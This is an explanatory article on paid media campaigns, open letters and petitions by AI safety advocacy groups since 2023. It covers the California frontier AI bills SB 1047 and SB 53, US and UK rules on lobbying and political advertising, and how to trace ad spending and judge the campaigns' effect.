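# Paid media campaigns by AI safety advocacy groups since 2023

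## What paid advertising about AI risk is and how it can be traced

Since 2023, groups that warn of catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have bought advertising in the United States and Britain. They have paid for billboards, newspaper ads, digital ads, television spots, sponsored segments in videos and cinema ads. Much of this is issue advertising, which concerns a policy question rather than a product or the election of a candidate. The groups have used some ads to support particular bills and others to call for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks.

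In a hypothetical but typical purchase, a group rents a billboard near the state capitol in Sacramento for the month before a vote on an AI bill. The billboard shows the bill's number, the legislature's phone number and a sentence about the danger. Commuters and legislators' staff see it from the road, and a local reporter may photograph it. The group pays for the billboard because it can choose the wording, place and week, which it can't do with a press release.

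The billboard is paid media, which is space or time that a group buys to carry its own message. If the reporter writes a story about it, the story is earned media, or news coverage that the group doesn't pay for. Calling the telephone number is the call to action, meaning what the group asks its audience to do.

Six organizations recur in these campaigns. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, drew wide attention in 2023 with an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI, a London group, presses British and American lawmakers to ban superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, spent about two decades on the theory of making AI safe before it began trying to persuade the public and governments to halt AI development. Encode, which began as the youth group Encode Justice, lobbies for state and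 federal AI laws. Economic Security California Action is a state advocacy group that worked on economic policy before it took up AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit.

### The two California bills

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced two of the bills that advertisers supported. Both were frontier AI bills, which regulate the developers of the most capable models.

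The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, which covered anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. These developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and take reasonable care against "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message that the bill singled out models by size and cost, so it could miss smaller dangerous ones while putting strict standards on harmless uses of large ones.

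SB 53 followed a year later. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and fines them up to $1 million per violation. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not punish whistleblowers. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he praised it for balancing the protection of communities with the growth of the industry.

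The second bill, SB 53, drops the first bill's requirements for a shutdown capability and audits. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Kara Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) calls it "a pared down version" of the first. Between the two bills, Newsom convened a group of academics to advise on frontier models, and a California Assembly committee analysis presents SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

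Some of the advertisers were also involved in the legislative process. Three of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded jointly to the 2024 veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and another group, the Secure AI Project, as the bill's "source", the term used in Sacramento for outside groups that sponsor a bill. A sponsor can talk directly to the office of the bill's author, which makes it harder to tell what its ads added.

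### From an advertisement to a law

Advertisers measure how often an ad is shown in impressions. Each showing to one person is one impression, so a person who sees the ad ten times counts as ten. Advertisers pay by CPM, the price of a thousand impressions. At an illustrative CPM of $20, a budget of $50,000 buys 2.5 million impressions. If each viewer sees the ad ten times, it reaches 250,000 people. If one in a thousand of them then writes to a legislator, the 2.5 million impressions have produced 250 letters, at $200 each.

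For an ad to change a law, roughly six things have to happen in order:

1. Someone sees it.
2. They remember it.
3. They believe it.
4. They act on it, by writing or calling.
5. A lawmaker notices.
6. The lawmaker decides differently because of it.

(There is a shortcut: a lawmaker may see the billboard in person, or read about it in the news, and skip the public altogether.)

A campaign can measure the first step, exposure, fairly well. Online platforms count impressions, but billboard owners estimate theirs from traffic, which does not show how many people read the board. To measure memory, a group can commission a survey that asks people whether they recall the ad, ideally both in places where it ran and in places where it did not. To measure belief, it can run a message test, an experiment that shows people different messages, ideally at random, and compares their answers afterwards.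 Such a test can establish that a message persuades people who sit through it, but not that a billboard persuaded anyone who drove past.

The actions people take in response to an ad are the easiest of its effects to trace. If the ad links to a form that emails a legislator, the group knows how many emails were sent. That count misses people who phoned without being asked to and includes people who would have written anyway.

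There are few measurements of what happens after that. Outsiders learn whether a lawmaker noticed an ad only if the lawmaker or an aide tells them. To know whether the ad was decisive, they would also need to know what the lawmaker would have done without it, and a single governor's decision offers no comparison group. Many people were also lobbying over SB 1047 at once. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Scott Kohler, 2024) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, several trade associations and former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi among the critics, with the AI company Anthropic and the prize-winning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton on the other side. Newsom's veto message doesn't mention advertising or letters from the public, but this proves little because governors seldom credit pressure. His stated reasons are not a sure guide to what moved the decision either, since SB 53, which he signed, kept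 the threshold of 10^26 operations, though with lighter duties attached.

### The rules that shape the ads

In the United States, a nonprofit's tax category determines how much it may spend on ads about a bill. Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can receive tax-deductible gifts. In return, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of what they do, and they may not take sides in elections at all (Justin Chung, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, 2025).

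A charity that wants a clearer limit than "no substantial part" can choose the expenditure test, which sets a numerical one. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale, which starts at 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its purposes and tapers to 5%, with a ceiling of $1 million a year. Grassroots lobbying, which works through appeals to the public, has a separate limit of a quarter of that amount. A charity with a $10 million budget may therefore spend $650,000 on lobbying, including at most $162,500 on grassroots work, and no charity's grassroots limit exceeds $250,000. A charity that goes over a limit owes a 25% tax on the excess, so a large charity that spent $1 million on grassroots lobbying ads would owe $187,500. If it normally exceeded the limit by more than 50%, it would lose its tax exemption.

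Those numbers look low for a national campaign, but their effect depends on which ads count. Under the Treasury's definition, in *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), an ad counts only if it refers to specific legislation, reflects a view on it, and encourages the audience to act. Encouragement includes telling people to contact a legislator, printing a legislator's phone number, supplying a petition, or naming a legislator who opposes the ad's position or is undecided.

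Under this test, an ad is not grassroots lobbying if it only praises a pending bill, or if it asks for action without referring to a bill. The regulation gives the example of a pamphlet with a coupon, printed with "I support a drug-free America," for readers to send to their legislators. The pamphlet does not count toward the limit because the slogan does not refer to a specific proposal. A charity can likewise warn about AI, and even invite people to write to their legislators about it, as long as it does not refer to specific legislation. This gives charities a reason to prefer general warnings to ads about a particular bill.

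The IRS presumes that a paid ad is grassroots lobbying if it appears within two weeks before a legislative vote on a highly publicized bill, takes a view on the bill's subject, and either mentions the bill or urges people to contact legislators. A group can rebut the presumption by proving that it runs such ads regularly or that the timing had nothing to do with the vote. In one of the regulation's examples, a group runs ads for three weeks calling a gun bill outrageous, a committee defeats the bill sixteen days after the last ad, and none of the ads counts as grassroots lobbying. The presumption covers television, radio, billboards, and general newspapers and magazines, but online ads and sponsored videos are not on the list.

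These rules apply only to charities that have chosen the expenditure test, and Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had done so. The rest are subject to the "no substantial part" test, which has no clear threshold. Under that test, an appeal to the public can count as lobbying even if it mentions no specific legislation.

Groups that want more political freedom organize under section 501(c)(4), the category for social welfare organizations. They may lobby without limit and may support candidates as long as that is not their primary activity. However, donors cannot deduct their gifts, according to an archived IRS chart, *Common Tax Law Restrictions on Activities of Exempt Organizations*. Groups therefore commonly pair a charity that does research and education with a sister organization, often with "Action" in its name, that lobbies on legislation.

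Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance, confirms in *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* that they may take unlimited money from individuals, companies and unions. They may urge people to vote for or against a named candidate, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that they may not give money to candidates.

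British law is stricter about the medium of political advertising but barely regulates the amount spent. The *Communications Act 2003* prohibits political advertising on television and radio. The ban covers any ad from a body whose aims are wholly or mainly political, and any ad directed towards a political end, which includes changing the law in Britain or abroad, influencing government policy, or swaying opinion on a matter of public controversy. A group that exists to get superintelligence banned would be barred on the first ground, whatever its ad contained. Under the broadcasting code of the ASA, the British advertising watchdog, "political" means more than party political, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, decides each case. Because the ban applies only to broadcasters, such a group could still advertise on posters, in newspapers and cinemas, and in online video.

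### Where the money shows up

No single register in either country lists a group's ad spending. Researchers have to work out the total from records that officials and companies designed for other purposes.

The ad libraries that Meta and Google maintain are the quickest sources to consult. Anyone can search them for the ads a group has run, and they give ranges for spending and impressions on ads the company classes as political. The two companies define that category differently. Google's American version centers on elections, so its library may list a general warning about AI without a spending range. The libraries don't cover billboards or newspaper ads. They also omit fees that a group pays directly to a YouTube presenter, because that money never passes through the platform's ad system.

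American nonprofits file an annual tax return, Form 990, with a schedule for lobbying and political activity, and both are public. These filings are the best source for a group's total yearly spending, but they do not break it down by campaign and generally do not show donors' names. They also arrive late. With the usual extension, a group on a calendar year can file as late as mid-November of the following year, so spending on a January 2025 ad might not be reported until November 2026.

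California's lobbying reports are faster and more detailed. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC)'s *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More* includes payments for urging other people to contact state officials, as ads with a call to action do. A group without a lobbyist must file once such payments reach $5,000 in a quarter, according to the FPPC's *Other Payments to Influence Fact Sheet* (2016). Filers must itemize payments of $2,500 or more by payee, amount and purpose, with a purpose code for grassroots campaigns, according to a law firm's newsletter, *California Adopts New Disclosure Rules Affecting Lobbyist Employers*. An ad that alarms people without asking them to do anything may never appear in these reports. The FPPC's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) sets October 31 as the deadline for July through September. Newsom decided on both SB 1047 and SB 53 on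 September 29, so a group could lawfully disclose its summer spending a month after the decision.

Federal election filings name a super PAC's donors and list its spending for or against candidates. If a donor is itself a 501(c)(4) group, the money usually can't be traced further. Other organizations must also report if they buy ads that openly call for a candidate's election or defeat, according to the FEC's *Other filers*. Ads that only mention a candidate shortly before a vote can require a separate report, but that rule doesn't cover print or the internet, according to another law firm's *Federal Electioneering Communication Rules Apply Starting September 6*. Pure issue advertising, which is most of what the AI safety charities buy, does not appear in FEC records.

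Because official records are so patchy, newspapers usually report the figure the group announced, which is an upper limit rather than the amount spent. A "$10 million campaign" may run over two years, include salaries, polling and production, or end early because the bill died or a donor withdrew. The group also has a motive to announce a large figure, since it attracts unpaid press coverage before the first ad has run. Only an invoice, a filed report or a tax return can establish what the group paid.

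## The first campaigns, 2023 to mid-2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in the spring of 2023 prominent researchers signed open letters that called for a pause in AI development or warned of human extinction. Within months, small groups with modest budgets were paying for billboards and airtime. The Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian association funded by donations and subscriptions, bought ads in three countries during 2023. ControlAI, founded in October 2023, ran three campaigns in about nine months, though it is unclear how much of that work was advertising.

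### The Campaign for AI Safety

Nik Samoylov, the Queensland founder of the market-research company Conjointly, created the Campaign for AI Safety in 2023, according to Startup Daily's *A majority Australians see AI as a negative*. The group wanted a moratorium on making AI more capable and considered ordinary regulation insufficient. In September 2023 it welcomed several new government proposals, including SB 294, Scott Wiener's forerunner to SB 1047, but complained that none of them would prevent or delay superintelligence.

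In an early newsletter, the Campaign for AI Safety thanked its donors and paying subscribers and reported an account balance of $2,073.24, without specifying American or Australian dollars. Samoylov added that the campaign spent more than that each week, so either donations were arriving steadily or someone, perhaps Samoylov, was making up the difference. The group's total spending on advertising is unknown.

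The same newsletter announced a test radio ad on two stations in Cairns, a city in northern Queensland. The only finding Samoylov reported was that the ad needed to mention AI in several places, because some people tune in halfway through. Testing in a single city also made it possible to compare opinion there with opinion in a similar city without the ad, but Samoylov mentioned no such survey.

By about early June 2023 the group had launched "fresh billboards" in San Francisco, Samoylov wrote. He said it was focusing on that city alone for the moment and asked for donations to reach others. He credited a supporter, Dee Kathuria, with the wording and design. He did not quote the text or give the number of billboards or their price, so we can't estimate how many people could have seen them or tell what the ads asked them to do. He also did not explain the choice of city, though OpenAI and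 Anthropic both have their headquarters there.

In September the group began asking for donations for ads in London, ahead of the international AI Safety Summit that the British government was to host at Bletchley Park. In late October the Campaign for AI Safety described the result as "a small-scale billboard campaign" for a pause on AI scaling, the practice of training ever larger models with more computing power.

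No count of calls, letters or website visits from any of these ads has been found. The group also promoted Greg Colbourn's British parliamentary petition for a worldwide moratorium. It reported 48 signatures in both September and October, though it may have reused the same paragraph. Nothing connects the petition to the billboards, so the signatures don't measure the ads' effect, but they suggest that few people in Britain were ready to act on the group's appeals.

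Even sympathizers disagreed about whether to advertise at all. A supporter reposted the early newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety, and declared the question of whether to do mass outreach "over" because several groups had already started. One reader found this hostile and replied that clumsy outreach could do "significant harm to future efforts". Another participant, who broadly shared the supporter's view, answered that only a few months might remain to secure a pause. The disagreement was therefore partly about how much time remained. If a pause had to come within months, a bad first impression would matter little because there would be no later campaign to harm, but with more time it could make every later conversation with a lawmaker harder. Neither side offered evidence about how the public or politicians would react.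 Both could support message testing, which the skeptical reader praised.

### Testing the phrase "God-like AI"

Samoylov cared most about testing at the time. He planned a handbook on how to communicate the risk of extinction from AI and call for a moratorium, and he invited supporters to submit narratives for the group to test in surveys. The group also used surveys to test billboards.

The Campaign for AI Safety tested the phrase "God-like AI", meaning AI with powers far beyond human ones, among others. It did not resonate well, especially with older people. The group then tried alternatives and, in its newsletter of about early June, compared them on "agreeableness" and "concern", which presumably mean how readily people accepted a phrase and how much it worried them.

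None of the alternatives with a similar meaning beat "godlike AI" on both concern and agreeableness. "Uncontrollable AI" and "killer AI" caused more concern, but people found them less agreeable. People found "superintelligent AI species" more agreeable but less concerning, as they did a longer phrase that compared humans beside AI to two-year-olds beside adults. The group concluded that "godlike AI" was a decent working term to use alongside others, particularly for younger audiences. This softened the earlier finding but didn't reverse it, because the retest showed no sign that older people liked the phrase more than before.

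The group also found that "godlike AI" outperformed "God-like AI". Some readers may have taken the capital letter as a religious reference, but the result could also be random, since comparing many phrases usually produces a few differences by chance. Samoylov's summary includes no sample sizes or scores that would help judge this. It is also unclear whether any of the tested phrases appeared on a billboard.

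Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, criticized the tests. According to Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, she argued that the Campaign for AI Safety and another group, the Existential Risk Observatory, were using surveys to find the wording that would best frighten each audience into supporting severe restrictions on AI. She cited, for example, a finding that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. The Campaign for AI Safety replied in its October newsletter that she had cherry-picked screenshots to fit "a contrived narrative", and added that thanks to her more people knew about its work.

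Weiss-Blatt was right about the purpose of the tests. Samoylov had written openly that he was looking for narratives that could convince people of the need for a moratorium, which is different from finding out what people think. But tailoring words to an audience is common in politics and commerce, and it misleads people only if the words are false or a group tells different audiences incompatible things. Her worry about the influence of small groups on policy is also hard to reconcile with a petition that had 48 signatures.

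The group also commissioned or ran opinion polls, which brought it unpaid news coverage. Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023) reports a text-message survey of 1,481 Australians, conducted with the group in August 2023. Half the sample rated the statement that AI creates more problems than it solves, and the other half rated the reverse, which guards against people's tendency to agree with statements they are shown. Across both halves, 57% thought AI created more problems than it solved. Asked whether AI presented a risk of human extinction within twenty years, 20% said yes. Several Australian trade and business publications covered the poll, and Sky News mentioned it.

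When Roy Morgan repeated the extinction question in October 2025, the share saying yes had risen to 25%. The rise is more than sampling error would easily explain, but it is weak evidence that the group's advertising worked, because its only known ad in Australia was the test in Cairns and two years of news about AI had come in between. The second wave of the group's own tracking survey, in late August 2023, found concern about existential risk steady, but a national survey was unlikely to detect the effect of billboards in one city.

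It is not clear what became of the Campaign for AI Safety after the London billboards. In its late October 2023 newsletter, the group was still asking for donations to pay for them.

### ControlAI at the Bletchley Park summit

In that newsletter the group mentioned that ControlAI was doing "bigger campaigning in London". ControlAI was only weeks old. *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, published by ControlAI, explains that ControlAI's founders set it up in October 2023, in the run-up to the summit, to fight what AI companies call responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a company lists dangerous abilities its models might develop and promises certain safeguards before it trains or releases models that have them. Supporters see this as a way to make further progress conditional on safety. ControlAI thought the policies would let the companies keep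 scaling without real limits and feared that governments would endorse them at Bletchley.

ControlAI asked instead for strict limits on scaling and a new international safety organization. It also commissioned YouGov, a polling company, to survey the British public. According to the Campaign for AI Safety's summary, 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities, and 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. The poll was useful for arguing to politicians that voters already agreed, but it was taken before the summit, so it can't show that the campaign changed anyone's mind.

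How much ad space ControlAI bought, and what it paid, is unknown. ControlAI mentions no ads or costs in its own account of the campaign. Much of the visible activity was unpaid press coverage. ControlAI lists eight news items from the last third of October, in outlets including the *Guardian*, the *Sun*, the *Daily Star* and GB News. Several headlines repeated a warning that AI had a one in four chance of ending in catastrophe, and one item was an opinion piece in the *Daily Mail* by ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti.

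ControlAI claims four achievements at Bletchley. It says it made AI a front-page topic for British journalists, and that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave a speech recognizing AI as a major extinction risk. It also says that Sunak refused to use the term "responsible scaling policies" when asked about them, and that the summit's communiqué did not endorse them.

The speech is weak evidence of the campaign's influence, because Sunak had promised to look into existential risk from AI by about early June, four months before ControlAI existed. Even without a campaign, the press would have covered a summit hosted by the prime minister. The claims about scaling policies are closer to what ControlAI was asking for. Sunak's avoidance of the term would be stronger evidence if he had used it freely before, and so would its omission from the communiqué if an earlier draft had contained an endorsement.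 ControlAI says that it "reversed" an endorsement, but it cites no such draft. Texts that many governments have to agree on omit a great deal for reasons unrelated to lobbying.

The next campaign followed immediately, in November and December 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI Past Campaigns*, a saved copy of the group's own list. As the European Union was finishing its AI Act, ControlAI campaigned against exempting foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The final agreement placed special rules on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This was the direction ControlAI wanted, but the negotiations began years before the group got involved, and it is not known to have bought any advertising for this campaign.

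### The deepfake campaign and the turn to extinction risk

From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes, a more familiar harm. Its *Campaign against Deepfakes* defines them as voices, images or videos that AI generates without the subject's consent and that a reasonable person would take for real. People use them for sexual imagery, fraud and misinformation. ControlAI proposed a ban across the whole supply chain, covering companies that supply the tools as well as people who make deepfakes. It drafted bills for Britain and the United States and took them to politicians and officials.

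By ControlAI's count, 64 legislators from the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures endorsed the policy. A member of the Scottish Parliament put forward a motion supporting the group by name. ControlAI also assembled an international coalition of organizations, most of which did not work on AI risk. It describes no ads as part of this lobbying and coalition-building.

The British government announced in April 2024 that it would make creating sexual deepfakes a crime, and ControlAI included the press release in its list of coverage. ControlAI doesn't count the measure among its achievements, which seems right, since a law against people who make the images is much narrower than a ban that reaches the suppliers of the tools. The 64 endorsements are the firmest result from ControlAI's first nine months. They are evidence that legislators would put their names to the policy, but not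 of what any of them did afterwards.

ControlAI's next listed campaign, which began in March 2025, was for a ban on superintelligence, and the group now campaigns on nothing else. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, explains why (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It argues that a ban would require governments to give up economic and military advantages and put pressure on countries that refused to join, so politicians would be tempted by half-measures at every stage. People who vaguely dislike AI, or who know only that it carries some frightening risks, would accept those half-measures. According to the paper, only people who understand that superintelligence could cause human extinction would insist on a ban, so raising awareness of other dangers is insufficient and "sometimes actively harmful".

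They also say that, contrary to common belief, ordinary people can follow the extinction argument without a gentler introduction. After more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, they report that most of the lawmakers had never heard anyone explain it. If they are right, a campaign about deepfakes is an unnecessary first step. This is a general argument for a single message, and ControlAI may have had other reasons for ending the deepfake campaign when it did.

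By ControlAI's own figures, its deepfake campaign gained the support of 64 legislators in about seven months, or roughly nine a month. Its later campaign on superintelligence gained 110 supporters in Britain in "little more than a year", which is nearly the same rate. These figures give little support to the argument that campaigning on deepfakes, which already have victims, brings in allies whom talk of extinction would put off. The comparison is rough, because the group's staff and contacts had changed between the campaigns and endorsing one may commit a legislator to more than endorsing the other.

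## Open letters and petitions on pausing AI and banning superintelligence

An open letter can get a group's message into the news without the group buying advertising space. The group writes a short text, persuades well-known people to sign it and alerts journalists. The signatories sign for free, and their names attract unpaid media coverage. The group still pays for staff to write the text and approach signatories, a website to collect names, promotion to bring in more signatures and, often, an opinion poll to release at the same time.

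The Future of Life Institute has organized more of these letters than any other group in this field. It confirms signatories' email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a team review the names. The institute's *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence* offered supporters prewritten social media posts and a template for adding an organization's logo to promote the 2025 letter. The institute has more than 35 staff and a newsletter with over 60,000 subscribers. How much it spent on any of its letters is unknown.

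Unlike the letters people sent to Newsom about SB 1047, the four main open letters and petitions do not refer to a particular bill, so a charity can promote them with less risk of using up its lobbying allowance.

### The two letters of 2023

The institute published the first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted 1,100 prominent technologists and researchers among the signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The number of signatories later passed 33,700, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which calls them all experts, although members of the public could also sign.

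The demand was specific enough for anyone to check whether the labs had met it, and no leading lab announced a pause. Musk went on to found his own lab, xAI, as Dawn noted in a later report on the institute's work.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that made no demand. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up discussion.

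The sentence named no policy, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, even though two months earlier the institute had asked their companies to stop training larger models. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 professors of AI also signed. But signers made no commitments, and some newspapers suspected the companies of seeking good publicity or rules that would suit them.

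Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked US adults about a pause in April 2023. In early June, three days after the center published its one-sentence statement, Rethink Priorities asked another sample whether they agreed with it. Pollsters can put a statement that short to the public word for word, which is harder to do with a long letter.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's next major letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, is brief, like the center's sentence, but it also makes a demand. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

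The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is now dated March 27, 2026, but the launch was on October 22, 2025. Fortune covered it that morning in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025). Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) at 12:01 a.m. Washington time, which suggests that the institute had given reporters the text in advance.

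Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, who had each signed at least one of the 2023 texts, signed this one too. Most of the new signatories came from outside technology, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; evangelical leaders; a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Prince Harry and Meghan. Researchers at several leading labs also signed. The signatories the institute highlighted do not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which is unsurprising because the text would prohibit something some of those companies were openly trying to build.

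Alongside the statement, the institute released a poll of 2,000 US adults. The public-affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted it online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), the pollsters first described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. They told respondents that many researchers thought such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

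The main result was that 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. This total combines the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it with the 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. The total is a reasonable measure of opposition to building it now, but nearly half of the 64% wanted something stricter than the statement, which allows for an end to the prohibition.

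Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He reached 95% by counting everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". The 64% figure is fairer, because the 95% includes about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, as well as people who took a middle position or were unsure.

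Even that figure may overstate how firm the support is. In the same survey, 66% rated possible human extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 67% rated solving major scientific challenges as a good reason to develop it. Respondents could also support more than one approach to regulation. Slow, heavily regulated development drew the most support, at 73%, followed by regulation like that for pharmaceuticals and then regulation like that for software, which is usually much lighter. Many people evidently wanted some regulation but hadn't settled on how strict it should be.

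The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence gained signatures quickly. It had over 800 at launch, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and by that evening the institute was advertising more than 15,000. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 32,214 later in October in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000 in its newsletter. The count was close to 65,000 around the end of the month, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. By June 2026 it was apparently 134,015.

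When the total was 71,390, it included 5,000 people who had signed a parallel petition by Ekō, an online group that campaigns against corporate abuses, rather than signing on the institute's own site. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, plex (2025) guessed that Ekō checked names less strictly. Even if that is right, Ekō's signatures were only 7% of the total at that point.

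### The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the claim of "millions"

Ekō had a much larger role in the next campaign. In late January 2026, the Future of Life Institute gathered unions, religious groups, and conservative and progressive organizations in New Orleans to finish a joint text. The institute wrote the preamble itself, according to its *Keep The Future Human* (2026). The coalition published the Pro-Human AI Declaration on March 4, and the press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), also promoted the institute's new television ads.

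The declaration has 33 principles under five themes. They include labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives in some cases of egregious harm. One principle, headed "No Superintelligence Race", repeats the 2025 demand and both its conditions. Endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and ControlAI. Bannon, Rice and Bengio signed again. The teachers' union and the family-policy institute could have endorsed the declaration for its other principles, so their endorsements are weaker evidence of enthusiasm for the ban than signatures on the 2025 statement.

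This text also came with a poll, described in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). On February 19 and 20, 1,004 likely US voters chose between opposing statements presented in pairs. The most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI, had 83% support. Few people would choose the opposite of that principle, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would weigh a ban on superintelligence against its drawbacks.

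Ekō then ran a public sign-up drive. Its appeal, *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), told supporters that the coalition had asked Ekō to help make this "the largest public campaign on AI in history" and that signers' names would go to policymakers and company executives. The appeal is more populist in tone than the declaration and attacks "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" (Altman runs OpenAI). Ekō tagged some of its links to identify visitors from social media, but it is unknown whether it paid for posts or ads there.

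People agreed to different things depending on which version of the appeal they saw. On *Pro Human Declaration*, an Ekō sign-up page with a goal of one million names, they endorsed the declaration's five themes. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* displayed the superintelligence principle above the form, but the pledge was a general one about AI that "serves humanity rather than replacing or diminishing people". Another version, Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), had the same pledge but omitted the superintelligence principle. In Ekō's *The Human Statement*, supporters signed one line, "Powerful AI must remain under meaningful human control", and Ekō encouraged each of them to share it with three friends.

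On September 4, 2026, Ekō's counter for that one-line statement showed 340,000 signatures, about a third of its target of one million. Twelve days later, Scripps News published *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026), a story featuring the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre. If "millions" meant signatures on this petition, Ekō would have needed about 138,000 new ones a day to reach even two million by then. The word may instead refer to the members of endorsing organizations, since the American Federation of Teachers alone has well over a million, or to the voters a poll represents, but neither is a count of signatories.

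The figure of 340,000 is the best available count of individual support, but it measures support for human control. Many people at AI companies want that and still oppose a ban on superintelligence. The petition had more than twice as many names as the 2025 statement, but its demand was much easier to accept.

In late August, someone posted a petition on Change.org, titled *Sign If You Agree*, that shared much of its wording with Ekō's appeal. It had two signatures when last checked. Ekō could email an existing list of supporters, which probably explains much of the difference in signatures.

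### Whether the letters changed anything

ControlAI has observed that a public statement brings a spike of news coverage but not lasting attention. Signatures on the 2025 statement followed a similar pattern. Nearly half of those gathered by June 2026 arrived in roughly the first ten days, and the rest took more than seven months. ControlAI also reports that most of the lawmakers it met had never heard anyone explain the extinction argument, which suggests that the 2023 letters did not make the argument as familiar as their organizers had hoped. ControlAI has an interest in this conclusion because it presents private meetings with lawmakers as a better method.

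Defenders answer that media coverage is the wrong measure of a letter's value. Mowshowitz argued that the 2025 statement was valuable for creating common knowledge, meaning that people know others share their view. A senator who worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Now that Hinton, Bannon and a retired admiral have signed, the senator can raise the subject and point to the list, even years after the news coverage ends. On this view, a letter can be useful without proposing a workable policy.

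According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of an exchange on X, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and others objected that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work and that one would be difficult to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

The text has the gaps Ball identified. It doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, how anyone would measure public buy-in, or how a regulator would recognize a dangerous project before it succeeded. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while the institute's own newsletter announced that 65,000 people had signed "to Ban the Development of Superintelligence". This vagueness probably helped attract such a wide range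 of people, but it left others to turn the demand into law.

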